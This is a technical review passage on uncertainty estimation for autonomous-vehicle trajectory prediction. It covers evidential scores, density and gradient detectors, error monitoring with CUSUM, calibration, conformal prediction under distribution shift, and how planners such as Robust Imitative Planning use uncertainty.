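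Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, calculated what a broad group of evidential classifiers, including PostNet, would learn under ideal training. If a manoeuvre has a true probability p_k and the regulariser has weight λ, the target is

α_k = 1 + p_k / λ

The formula does not include the size of the dataset. With λ = 0.01, the target at an even T-junction is 51 and 51, which an engineer would read as 100 recorded turns, but the target is the same for a thousand recordings as for a million. A trained network may not reach the ideal solution, so the counts it outputs can still vary between scenes.

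These objections are more about the size of the uncertainty estimates than about how they rank inputs. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), which introduced the four-output scheme, reports that uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs and rejects the claim that the method mixes up the two kinds of uncertainty.

Jürgens and colleagues note that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only ranking them correctly, and they suspect that evidential scores roughly estimate how densely the training data cover a region. Shen and colleagues also regard evidential methods as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the technique to clicks on ranked results, treats it as a useful heuristic. A planner could reasonably use such a score as an alarm once it has been tested on shifted data, but should not treat the pseudo-counts as numbers of recorded cases.

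### Density in the predictor's features

If evidential scores work mainly as density estimates, engineers can also fit a density directly. Wiederer and colleagues trained a version of HiVT on the Moscow scenes of Shifts and froze its encoder, which summarises each agent and its surroundings within 50 metres as a vector h of 128 numbers. They then fitted a mixture of six Gaussians, q, to the vectors from the training scenes. The score for a new scene is −log q(h), which is high when similar vectors were rare in training.

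A second small network receives the same features and estimates the forecast's weighted ADE. The two additions together take 0.14 milliseconds, about 5% of the predictor's running time. The table compares them with the average confidence of the predicted trajectories, the kind of score that the Shifts baselines use. A random order gives a retention area of 0.536, and a perfect order gives 0.190.

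| Score | AUROC for shifted scenes | Retention area |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 54.6% | 0.440 |
| Density of features | 56.8% | 0.440 |
| Estimated error | 52.3% | 0.232 |

Ranking by the estimated error achieved 88% of the possible improvement over a random order, but the estimated error hardly detected the new cities. The density detected them best but ranked errors poorly.

The error estimate was trained only on data from Moscow, but it also ranked forecasts almost as well in the new cities as in Moscow. Its retention area relative to a random order was 0.44 in the new cities and 0.43 in Moscow. This is encouraging for ordinary shifts, but the estimated errors could still be too large or too small even if their ranking is good.

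An AUROC of 56.8% is too low for a useful alarm. A variant whose forecasts all had the same fixed spread reached 59.3%. These figures may be slightly too high, because Wiederer and colleagues chose the number of Gaussians by its AUROC on development data that included shifted scenes. A density of features can detect only what the encoder has kept, so it would miss tram tracks if the encoder discarded them.

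### Forecasting the past

The observed past offers a way to test a predictor before the future arrives. De Vita and colleagues split it into two halves and compute their score as follows:

1. They stretch the first half of the agent's track to the length the encoder expects and pass it through the frozen encoder with the map.
2. A new decoder, trained on familiar scenes, forecasts the second half as a mixture of Gaussians.
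3. They compute the negative log-likelihood of the real second half.
4. They calculate the gradient of this loss with respect to the input of the decoder's last layer. Its length is the score.

The gradient measures how strongly a small change in the decoder's internal features would change the loss. It can separate cases that have the same loss. For a single Gaussian with standard deviation σ and error r, the gradient with respect to the forecast position has size r / σ²:

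| Forecast | σ | r | Loss, without its constant | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, with a large error | 1 m | 2.1 m | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Narrow, with a smaller error | 0.1 m | 0.3 m | 2.2 | 30 |

A high gradient can therefore indicate that a confident forecast was wrong, while a high loss may only mean that the scene was hard to predict. But the gradient also depends on the spread. An error of 0.1 metres is normal for the narrow forecast, yet it gives a gradient of 10, well above the wide forecast's 2.1. A familiar car that moves very steadily could therefore score higher than an unfamiliar car with a wide forecast.

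On Shifts, the last-layer gradient reached an AUROC of 71.0%, while the loss alone reached 51.0%, about the same as guessing. The gradient with respect to the encoding reached only about 60%, and the gradient with respect to all the parameters about 59%. De Vita and colleagues compared these gradients on Shifts, so the advantage of the last layer still needs to be confirmed on other real shifts.

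They also removed one manoeuvre at a time from the Argoverse training set and tried to detect it in the test set. The other methods in the table work on the encoder's features.

| Removed from training | Kernel density | Isolation forest | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 56.1% | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Left turns | 55.2% | 53.2% | 70.3% |
| Cars above the median top speed | 70.8% | 65.4% | 79.2% |

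These results are less reliable than they look. On Argoverse, the removed manoeuvres often had lower gradients than the familiar ones, the opposite of the pattern on Shifts, and the results varied noticeably between training runs. De Vita and colleagues suspect that removing so much data prevented the training from converging. If most unfamiliar cases have lower gradients, the AUROC exceeds 50% only when low gradients are treated as the sign of unfamiliarity, and a vehicle would have no way to determine in advance whether to look for low or high ones.

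The score did better in a driving simulator, where the researchers trained it on 10,000 collision-free episodes and measured it one second before each crash. Its AUROC was 96.1% at intersections, compared with 64% to 68% for the other methods, and 95.8% at roundabouts, compared with 85% to 91%. It took three to four milliseconds to compute. A vehicle one second from a crash is probably already moving unusually, so this is an easier task than recognising a new city.

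### Accumulating the errors of earlier forecasts

Neither features nor gradients from the past can detect a change that appears only in what agents do next, such as the effect of the unmapped roadworks at the T-junction. Guo and Su instead monitor forecast errors with CUSUM, a standard method for detecting a change in a sequence. After each new error e, it updates a running total:

total = max(0, previous total + log(g(e) / f(e)))

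Here f is the density of errors in familiar traffic and g is their density after the change. Suppose errors average 1 metre in familiar traffic and 2 metres after the change, with a standard deviation of 1 metre in both cases. Each update then adds e − 1.5 to the total, which cannot fall below zero. For errors of 1.2, 0.8, 2.5, 1.9, 3.0 and 2.6 metres, the total is 0, 0, 1.0, 1.4, 2.9 and 4.0. It passes an alarm threshold of 3.5 at the sixth error, although no single error would have triggered the alarm. Because the total cannot become negative, a long period of good forecasts does not delay a later alarm.

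Familiar traffic is more complicated than this, because a car may drive from a quiet motorway into a busy junction. Guo and Su (2025) found that errors fell into a low mode and a high mode in all three datasets they studied. For the predictor GRIP++, the high mode accounted for 6% of errors on a motorway and 33% in nuScenes. Their monitor assigns each error to the more likely mode and uses a separate threshold for each mode.

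With GRIP++, the monitor reached an AUROC of 93%, compared with 87% for CUSUM with a single distribution. These results require knowing g, the distribution of prediction errors in unfamiliar scenes, which is unrealistic for an unforeseen situation. In a comparison of assumptions, replacing a known g with only a fixed increase in errors raised the average detection delay from 8.2 to 12.4 steps and lowered the AUROC from 95% to 89.5%.

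The 2026 method of Guo and Su does not need g. It models errors in familiar traffic with a two-state hidden Markov model, a simple dynamic Bayesian network. The hidden state is either "low error" or "high error" and changes at random from step to step. The monitor groups errors into blocks of 50 and compares the distribution of pairs of successive errors in each block with the distribution expected in familiar traffic. The difference, D, is zero when the two distributions match. After each block, the monitor adds D − 0.05 to the running total, and it raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. Because it uses pairs, the monitor can detect that errors switch between low and high more often than before, even if their overall distribution has not changed.

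The AUROCs on the three datasets were:

| Detector | NGSIM, motorway | nuScenes, mixed city traffic | ApolloScape, dense city traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of each error separately | 71% | 64% | 58% |
| Gaussian mixture, each error separately | 74% | 69% | 62% |
| CUSUM with one distribution | 82% | 76% | 69% |
| The 2025 method | 88% | 82% | 77% |
| The 2026 method | 93% | 89% | 84% |

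The 2026 method raised false alarms in 24% of familiar cases on the motorway and 39% of those in dense city traffic when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the shifts. Its theory guarantees that, as the threshold rises, the average time between false alarms grows exponentially while the bound on the detection delay grows only linearly. The guarantee holds only if the 0.05 is smaller than the real difference between familiar and shifted errors, which nobody can check before the shift occurs.

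### Late alarms and unequal comparisons

The 93% for error monitoring and the 71.0% for the gradient score are not comparable because the monitor receives the errors of completed forecasts, while the gradient score uses only what the vehicle has observed when it makes the forecast. Guo and Su gave the single-error detectors in their table the same error sequence, so the Gaussian mixture there is a reduced version of Wiederer and colleagues' method, which normally uses 128 features and does not require the outcome.

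The shifts also differ. Guo and Su created theirs by moving recorded positions by up to 1 metre, half a metre on average. In the 2026 tests, this raised the average forecast error from 1.17 to 2.89 metres, so the monitor had to detect a more than twofold increase in its own input. On Shifts, by contrast, the weighted ADE of Wiederer and colleagues' predictor rose by only 20% in the new cities, from 1.03 to 1.23 metres. De Vita and colleagues' loss is also a realised forecast error, measured on the second half of the observed past, and it detected those cities no better than chance.

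Accumulating errors could help detect small increases in the mean error, but detecting them takes time. Under the simple Gaussian assumptions above, the running total rises by δ² / 2σ² per error on average, where δ is the increase in the mean error and σ is the standard deviation. With σ = 1 metre and a threshold of 5, an increase of 1.72 metres, as in the artificial shifts, takes about three errors to detect. An increase of 0.2 metres, as in the new cities, takes about 250, and more if successive errors are correlated. Guo and Su did not test their monitors on a real change of city.

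Even a fast alarm comes after the forecasts it concerns. If forecasts cover three seconds and a new error arrives every tenth of a second, an alarm with a 17-step delay comes 4.7 seconds after the first affected forecast. A vehicle moving at 50 kilometres per hour travels 65 metres in that time. Monitoring only the first half-second of each forecast would shorten the wait, but short forecasts are often accurate even when the predicted manoeuvre is wrong. Error monitoring therefore suits lasting changes, such as a faulty sensor or a district with different driving habits, better than a single encounter with a tram.

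## Calibration and guaranteed regions when the data change

An alarm can indicate that forecasts have become unreliable, but not how wide the predicted regions should be. Calibration methods set that width by comparing a model's predicted uncertainty with its errors on recordings it was not trained on. Some of these methods guarantee a certain level of coverage if those recordings resemble the traffic the vehicle encounters later.

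### One correction for all forecasts

Temperature scaling corrects the probabilities of an intention classifier. Engineers divide all its scores by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax, and choose the T with the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out data. If a left turn scores 4 points higher than a right turn, the left turn has a probability of 98%. With T = 2, the difference falls to 2 points and the probability to 88%. Scaling doesn't change the order of the manoeuvres, so accuracy stays the same.

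Variance scaling does the same for trajectories by multiplying every predicted variance by one factor. For Gaussian forecasts, the best factor is the average of (y − μ)² / σ² over the held-out cases. If a predictor gives a standard deviation of 0.5 metres but its errors are typically 1 metre, the factor is 4, which doubles the predicted standard deviation to 1 metre. If the errors grow to 2 metres in a new city and the predictor still gives 0.5, the corrected standard deviation is still 1 metre, half what it should be.

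### A separate correction for each forecast

Scaling the uncertainty of every forecast by a common factor also cannot help when some forecasts are too narrow and others too wide. In *CCTR*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) judged most forecasts on the first Argoverse dataset too narrow but about 14% too wide. Calibration error tended to rise with speed, acceleration and the length of the forecast, and to fall as the number of nearby cars increased.

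The method first adds a term to the training loss that penalises the difference between the predicted variance and the actual squared error. After training, a small second network, trained on the validation set, computes a separate variance factor for each forecast. Its inputs are the agent's speed and acceleration, its distance to other agents, the number of cars nearby and overhead images of the scene.

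The predictor HiVT had an expected calibration error (the average gap between stated and observed frequencies) of 14.9 points originally, 14.3 with one common factor and 13.0 with CCTR. With another predictor, removing the second network worsened the results more than removing the extra loss term did, so the individual factors probably account for most of the gain.

However, these errors are hard to interpret. The paper's formula counts an outcome at level p only if both of its coordinates lie below their predicted p-quantiles. If a forecast is perfectly calibrated and its errors in the two directions are independent, this happens with probability p², or 25% of the time at the 50% level. Such a forecast would have a gap between p and p² of 16.7 percentage points when averaged over all levels, and a maximum gap of 25. The five original predictors had average gaps of 14.9 to 15.7 points and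 maximum gaps of about 22. If the calculation followed the formula, gaps of this size are not evidence of overconfidence.

Cao and colleagues sorted one predictor's forecasts by variance into ten groups and compared each group's average variance with its average displacement error. The correlation between the two was −0.01 originally and 0.95 with CCTR. Group averages hide the scatter of individual errors, so 0.95 is not comparable with the correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 that Distelzweig and colleagues found for single scenes. The test scenes also came from Argoverse, so the result does not cover unfamiliar cities.

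### Calibration during training

Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, object that a correction after training leaves the predictor's own uncertainty as poor as before and needs extra data. They change the training loss instead. For a Gaussian forecast with mean μ and covariance Σ, the squared error in units of the stated spread is

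d² = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

If the forecasts are right, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the share of cases with d² below c is 1 − e^(−c/2). For two standard deviations (c = 4), the share is 86%. The new loss penalises the average gap between the shares observed across all pedestrians at a time step and the shares this formula gives. A second term penalises the distance between the predicted mean and the true position.

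The researchers trained the pedestrian predictor DSTIGCN once with the usual likelihood loss and once with the new one. They tested both versions on new data from the same recordings and on a set of recordings left out of training. The table gives the average gap between stated and observed coverage, in percentage points.

| Test set | Same recordings, likelihood loss | Same recordings, new loss | Left out, likelihood loss | Left out, new loss |
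|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 15.7 | 6.0 | 27.4 | 18.3 |
| HOTEL | 7.3 | 6.7 | 15.0 | 8.8 |
| ZARA | 8.9 | 7.1 | 10.3 | 14.4 |
| UNIV | 11.1 | 2.6 | 25.5 | 19.1 |

The new loss roughly halved the average calibration gap on familiar recordings. It reduced the gap by about a fifth on unseen ones, and made calibration worse on ZARA. With the new loss, the average gap was 5.6 points on familiar recordings and 15.2 on unseen ones, so only part of the calibration carried over to new places.

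The new loss also raised the average displacement error on ETH from 1.14 to 3.25 metres when training and testing used the same recordings. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. Because the loss pools all pedestrians, ellipses that are too wide for people walking straight can offset ellipses that are too narrow for people who turn.

### Split conformal prediction

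Conformal prediction guarantees coverage without assuming that errors are Gaussian or that the predictor is any good. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction:

1. Set aside n calibration cases that the predictor did not train on.
2. Choose a score, such as the distance between the forecast and the true final position, and compute it for every calibration case.
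3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where 1 − α is the target coverage.
4. Around each new forecast, draw the region of all positions whose score does not exceed this threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and a target coverage of 90%, the method uses the 90th smallest error, since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is 4 metres, the region is a circle with a radius of 4 metres around each forecast.

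The proof only involves counting. Suppose the 99 calibration cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning every order of the 100 is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is within the threshold if it is among the 90 smallest of the 100 errors, which has a probability of 90%. The guarantee holds even if the predictor is bad, but the regions are larger.

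The score determines the shape of the region. Dividing the error by the predicted standard deviation gives larger circles where the predictor is less certain. Chugh and Dorn scaled a predicted covariance in this way and brought their motorway regions close to 95% coverage. Using the negative of the predicted density as the score can give two separate regions at a T-junction, one for each turn.

### What the guarantee leaves out

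The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases, the coverage from one set has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 cases, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeatedly drew 1,000 calibration cases from nuScenes and reached at least 90% coverage in only 55% of the draws. Raising the threshold slightly increased that share to 89% and the average radius from 24.0 to 24.8 metres.

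The guarantee is also an average over scenes. If 90% of cars drive straight on and 10% turn, regions that always contain the first group and never the second have exactly 90% coverage. No method can guarantee the target for every possible input without further assumptions, but engineers can calibrate each scene type separately. Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, did this on the nuPlan dataset with eight-second forecasts. At a 90% target, they measured:

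| Scene type | Coverage of the whole path | Average area of the region |
|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 96.9% | 96 m² |
| Lane changes | 88.3% | 233 m² |
| Intersections | 91.6% | 691 m² |

An area of 691 square metres equals that of a square with sides of about 26 metres, which leaves a planner little room. The predictor returns several paths, and a case counts as covered if the region around any one of them contains the true path, so a planner would have to allow for the regions around all of them.

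Coverage of a whole path must be calibrated separately from coverage at each time step. If regions for 12 time steps each have 90% coverage, all 12 contain the true position in only 28% of cases when the misses are independent, and in 90% when they always coincide. One solution is to score each path by its largest error relative to the usual error at that time step, so that one threshold applies to all steps. Shu and colleagues instead estimate how the errors at different steps depend on one another.

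### A new city and a new manoeuvre

Long and colleagues also tested what happens when calibration and test cases differ. Their predictor assumes that each vehicle keeps its speed and heading for six seconds, and the score is the final distance error. With a random split of nearly 50,000 nuScenes trajectories, coverage was 90.1%, as intended.

Prediction errors were nearly the same in Boston and Singapore, although the two cities drive on opposite sides of the road. The 90th percentile error was 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 in the other, so a radius calibrated in Boston would nearly reach the target coverage in Singapore. The difference between driving straight and turning was much larger. The 90th percentile error was 20.2 metres for vehicles driving straight and 29.7 for turning ones, and calibrating on the first group and testing on the second reduced coverage to 66.9%.

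Coverage changes only if the scores change, and knowing that a city is new is a poor guide to whether they will. It also depends on the predictor. This one uses no map and has not learned which side people drive on, so it has no assumptions about either that could fail in Singapore. A neural predictor trained in Boston might do much worse in Singapore but still handle turns well.

A shift can also make regions too large. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), regions calibrated on slow nuScenes traffic contained 99.8% of the outcomes for vehicles above 5 metres per second, against a target of 90%. The paper treats this as evidence of robustness because coverage did not fall. However, these figures imply that calibrating on the fast vehicles would have given a smaller threshold, which would have covered less than 90% of the outcomes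 for the slow ones. The paper also reports average coverage of 90.9% on pedestrian scenes left out of training, but it used half of each new scene for calibration. This result therefore supports recalibrating in each new scene rather than reusing an old threshold.

### Reweighting and wider margins

Every repair replaces exchangeability with another condition:

| Repair | What must hold | What the vehicle needs |
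|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | Cases are exchangeable within each scene type | The type of each scene |
| Reweighting | Only the mix of scenes has changed, by a known ratio | Scenes from the new place, without outcomes |
| Wider margin | The shift stays below a stated limit | That limit |
| Online adjustment | Nothing about the data, but coverage holds only as a long-run average | The true outcome of each forecast |

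*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced reweighting, which gives each calibration score a weight proportional to p_new(x) / p_old(x), or how common its scene x is in the new data relative to the old. Suppose junctions make up 10% of the calibration cases and ordinary streets 90%, and a radius of 4 metres misses 55% of outcomes at junctions and 5% on streets, for an overall coverage of 90%. In a district where half of the cases are at junctions, the same radius covers only 70%. Reweighting counts each junction case 5 times and each street case 0.56 times, which raises the radius until the weighted share of misses is 10%.

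Uneven weights make the result less stable. With the weights above, 1,000 calibration cases give a result about as stable as 360 equally weighted ones would. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one small group of inputs has a weight of 21, which makes simple bounds as loose as they would be with a calibration set 21 times smaller. If the calibration data contain no trams, there are no tram cases to weight more heavily, and only an unlimited region would keep the guarantee at the junction with the tram line.

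Estimating the ratio is a further difficulty. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) derives the method for a known ratio, but a vehicle would have to estimate it from whole scenes with maps and many agents. Reweighting also requires that agents behave as before in any given scene, so it cannot correct for the roadworks missing from the map. It may not fully correct for the shift from straight driving to turning either. If two cars approach a junction in the same way and only one turns, the difference is in p(y|x), which reweighting the scenes does not change.

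For gradual change, Angelopoulos and Bates describe a simpler method that weights cases by age. If each case has 0.99 times the weight of the next more recent one, a case from 100 steps ago has 37% of the weight of a new one.

An engineer can widen the margin without the ratio, but must decide how large a shift to allow for. Long and colleagues raise the quantile and add a fixed distance to the threshold. For the turning vehicles, allowing for 5 percentage points of probability and 5 metres gave a radius of 30.2 metres and a coverage of 90.5%. A stricter version, meant to hold for nearly every calibration set, needed 36.7 metres and covered 96.9%. Calibrating on turning vehicles would have given a radius close to 30.2 metres, but without data on turning vehicles an engineer would not know that 5 metres was the right allowance. In Long and colleagues' tests on images, coverage fell again once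 the distortions became stronger than the allowance. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies a similar limit to regions that cover all agents and time steps together.

### Online adjustment and CUQDS

A vehicle that keeps observing can adjust its regions from its own misses. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, update the allowed miss rate after every case:

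α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target miss rate, err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which enlarges the next region, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. The changes balance at nine hits per miss. Whatever the data, the average miss rate over T cases differs from 10% by at most 181/T, so after 18,100 cases it is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the target.

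That guarantee applies only to average coverage over time. A method that returned an unlimited region nine times and an empty one the tenth time would also have 90% coverage. The proof relies on unlimited regions, which the method returns when α_t falls below zero and which always contain the true outcome. Gibbs and Candès warn that a large step size can make regions swing between too wide and too narrow, while a small one adapts slowly. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) studies how much requiring long-run coverage adds to the error of online prediction.

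Huang, He and Miao (2025), in *CUQDS*, adapted online adjustment to trajectories:

1. A Gaussian process, a model that compares inputs by similarity, trains together with an existing predictor and supplies a standard deviation σ. It is larger when the agent's past track differs from a small set of patterns that summarise the training tracks.
2. Validation scenes supply a first multiplier q.
3. For each new case, the interval extends q · σ to either side of the forecast.
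4. Once the true path is known, the method records whether the interval missed it.
5. It then adds η(average miss rate − 0.1) to q, where η is a step size.

If q is 2, η is 0.5 and the average miss rate is 30%, q rises to 2.1. With a σ of 1 metre, the interval then extends 2.1 metres to either side instead of 2. On Argoverse, with a 90% target, the coverage was:

| Predictor | σ without adjustment | CUQDS |
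|---|---|---|
| HiVT | 60.3% | 83.2% |
| LaneGCN | 49.7% | 74.6% |
| LBA | 57.0% | 72.1% |
| LBF | 56.9% | 71.6% |

CUQDS improved coverage for every predictor but did not reach 90% for any of them, even over 39,472 test cases. One reason may be that it uses the average miss rate, which changes slowly. The average already includes about 40,000 validation cases when testing starts, so if it begins at 10%, a hundred misses in a row raise it only to 10.2%. Gibbs and Candès's method avoids this delay by adjusting to each miss separately.

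For LaneGCN, split conformal prediction covered only 40.2%, less than the unadjusted σ did. Its multiplier must therefore have been below 1, so σ looked too wide on the validation scenes but was far too narrow on the test scenes. Huang and colleagues treat this as an effect of distribution shift. But both sets come from Miami and Pittsburgh, and coverage fell about twice as much as it did between straight driving and turning in nuScenes, so something else probably contributed.

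CUQDS also needs the true path after every forecast. Its evaluation had to use Argoverse's validation scenes because the official test set does not include the true paths. On the road, the method has the same delay as error monitoring, and it gets the true path only if the vehicle can still detect the agent.

The vehicle's own driving can also invalidate the calibration. If wider regions make the vehicle keep a larger distance, other drivers may pull into the gap more often than they did in the calibration recordings. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) addresses this by calibrating the regions, letting the vehicle drive with them, collecting the other agents' new trajectories and calibrating again, until the regions stop changing. The proof that they stop changing assumes that small changes in the regions cause only limited changes in how the other agents behave.

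## What a planner gains from the uncertainty

Once a forecast comes with regions and probabilities, the planner has to decide how to respond to them. It can keep a larger distance from other agents, weigh each possible future by its risk, switch to a cautious fallback plan, or ask a person to take over. These responses suit different kinds of uncertainty:

| Response | Uncertainty it suits | Example |
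|---|---|---|
| Wider margin | Short-term aleatoric, the scatter around one path | A cyclist wobbles within the lane |
| Weighing futures by risk | Long-term aleatoric, the choice among manoeuvres | A car may turn left or right |
| Cautious fallback | Epistemic, where slowing down is safe | A junction has an unfamiliar tram line |
| Handover to a person | Epistemic, where a person has time to react | Roadworks change the lanes for the next kilometre |

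Waiting often resolves aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a car at a T-junction shows within a second or two which way it is turning. Waiting reduces epistemic uncertainty less, because unless someone updates the predictor after one car crosses the tram line, it will be no better at forecasting the next one.

### How one wide region blocks the road

Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb and a car will arrive in five seconds. By then the pedestrian will either still be there or have reached the far pavement, 8 metres away, and the predicted position has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in each case. A prediction with two separate modes leaves the middle of the road free, but a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance has a 95% interval almost 16 metres wide. A planner that treats all the uncertainty as noise around one path may therefore find no safe way through and stop,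 which is called freezing.

*Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation* (Nayak and Eskandarian, 2025) tests an uncertainty-aware planner on a small simulated robot among recorded pedestrians. An ensemble of three networks forecasts each pedestrian's path, and the three forecasts are merged into one Gaussian, so aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty widen the same ellipse. The robot collided when the planner used only a single predicted path per pedestrian. When the planner used the ellipses, the robot kept 0.92 metres away and its path was only 5% longer.

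They also compared three ways of enforcing the distance. A hard constraint keeps the robot outside a circle that includes one standard deviation of the forecast. A chance constraint limits the probability of a collision. A control barrier function limits how quickly the robot may approach the circle. The averages over five runs were:

| Constraint | Path length | Time to goal | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
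| Hard | 38.1 m | 20.0 s | 100% |
| Chance | 19.4 m | 21.6 s | 60% |
| Control barrier function | 16.8 m | 10.8 s | 100% |

The barrier function uses the same circle as the hard constraint, so the long detours probably came from reacting late rather than from the size of the region.

In a corridor 3 metres wide, the robot with the chance constraint found no path for about a second and moved backwards. If a pedestrian walks down the middle of such a corridor, a robot 0.6 metres wide has 0.75 metres to spare on either side. A 5% limit on the collision probability requires a margin of 1.64 standard deviations, so the robot can't pass if the standard deviation exceeds 0.46 metres. The test probably exaggerates the problem, because recorded pedestrians can't step aside for a robot.

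### Separate futures in the planner

The 2024 comparison by Shao and colleagues measured what a planner gains from keeping the futures separate. Their planner generates 241 candidate trajectories, computes the risk of each (the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm) under every mode of every network, and then combines the results. Suppose another car has a 90% chance of turning left and a 10% chance of turning right, and a plan has a 1% chance of a collision if the car turns left and a 40% chance if it turns right. If the harm is the same in both cases, the weighted risk is 4.9%, the risk under the most likely mode is 1%, and the worst-case risk is 40%.

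They tested the planner in CommonRoad, a simulator with motorways, intersections and T-junctions, on about 400 scenarios held out from training. The ensemble had five networks, and the multimodal predictors had four modes.

| What the planner uses | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-velocity forecast | 73.2% | 26.0% |
| One predicted path, no uncertainty | 78.6% | 20.6% |
| Short-term aleatoric uncertainty | 83.9% | 15.4% |
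| Short-term and long-term aleatoric | 86.7% | 12.5% |
| Short-term aleatoric and epistemic, merged into one Gaussian | 84.6% | 14.6% |
| Short-term aleatoric and epistemic, networks kept separate | 88.5% | 10.7% |
| All three kinds | 91.4% | 7.8% |

Merging the five forecasts into one Gaussian removed most of the benefit of having an ensemble. The planner also discards candidates that would hit a predicted path, and much of the gain came from this step. When the planner kept the risks separate but checked candidates against only the average path, 13.8% of runs ended in a collision. Checking against each network's path lowered this to 10.7%.

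The vehicle's average speed was 5% higher when the planner used all three kinds of uncertainty than when it used none, so the vehicle did not become overly cautious. It collided in 8.3% of runs when the planner took the worst case over the networks and in 7.8% when it took the average, a small difference of about two scenarios.

Shao and colleagues then hid some agents behind obstacles and added noise to the observed motion. In the hardest version, the collision rate rose to 19.5% with short-term uncertainty alone and 12.8% with the ensemble added. It was 13.3% with all three kinds of uncertainty, so the extra modes no longer helped.

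### Robust Imitative Planning

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, made disagreement part of the choice of plan. Their method, Robust Imitative Planning (RIP), trains an ensemble to imitate an expert driver, so its networks predict the vehicle's own path instead of other agents' paths. It works as follows:

1. Each network k computes log q_k(y | x), the log-likelihood that an expert would drive plan y in scene x.
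2. The planner combines these values into one score and adds a term that rewards ending near the destination.
3. It adjusts the plan by gradient steps to maximise the total.
4. It computes the variance of the networks' log-likelihoods for the chosen plan, which serves as the measure of disagreement.

The rule in step 2 determines how cautious the vehicle is. With three networks and two plans that end equally near the destination, the scores might be:

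| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst case | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | −1 | −1 | −10 | −4 | −10 | 18 |
| Stay behind | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | 0 |

A planner that uses the average would overtake, while one that uses the worst case would stay behind. A planner would also stay behind if it subtracted more than 0.06 times the variance from the average. Filos and colleagues mention this penalised average, but the two versions of RIP they tested use the worst case and the plain average.

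Even taking the plain average is fairly cautious, because it averages the logarithms of the probability densities, so a very low density from a single network can nearly rule out a plan. With this average, overtaking comes out 2.7 times as likely as staying behind. Averaging the densities themselves, as an ordinary ensemble does, would make it 36 times as likely.

An adaptive version, AdaRIP, requests help from a human driver when the variance exceeds a threshold. It stores the driver's response as a new training example and updates the networks during the drive. Engineers set the threshold on validation data so that no more than a chosen share of dangerous cases goes undetected.

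### Results on CARNOVEL

To test the method, Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks in the CARLA simulator. They trained the networks on driving by CARLA's autopilot in one town, then tested them on turns at unusual angles, a busy town, hills and roundabouts. The table shows the share of runs that reached the destination without an infraction.

| Method | Unusual turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
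|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network (Deep Imitative Model) | 74% | 47% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, best case | 69% | 51% | 75% | 6% |
| RIP, average | 84% | 65% | 98% | 38% |
| RIP, worst case | 87% | 63% | 88% | 42% |

The best-case version judges each plan by the highest score any network gives it, and it was the worst of the four at roundabouts. Having several networks is evidently not enough if the planner follows the most optimistic one. The gains on hills and at roundabouts are the most convincing, though most runs at roundabouts still failed. On unusual turns, the standard errors are 11 to 14 percentage points, about as large as the improvement, and the averaging version committed more infractions per kilometre than the single network.

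To test detection, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes per method that led to a crash and recorded the uncertainty four seconds beforehand. RIP's variance was a useful warning, but the single network's likelihood was not. AdaRIP's success rate rose as it received more demonstrations, but CARLA's autopilot supplied them immediately, whereas a human driver needs time to understand the situation. The researchers also warn that the updates need many examples and can make the networks lose what they had learned. *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2022) later used CARNOVEL with RIP as a baseline.

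### Later tests of the variance score

Distelzweig and colleagues applied RIP's variance to forecasts of other vehicles on nuScenes. Its correlation with the forecast error was only 0.04 to 0.17, compared with 0.21 to 0.28 for mutual information. On their corrupted scenes, mutual information had the higher correlation in 41 of 42 comparisons.

They attribute the difference to RIP's score being a heuristic. A more specific reason may be that the score depends heavily on how narrow the forecasts are. Suppose two networks' forecasts are half a metre apart and the planner evaluates a plan at the centre of one of them. If both forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the variance of the log-likelihoods is 0.06. With a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the variance is 39, although the forecasts are no further apart. A harmless difference on a quiet road, where forecasts are narrow, can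 therefore score higher than a serious one at a junction.

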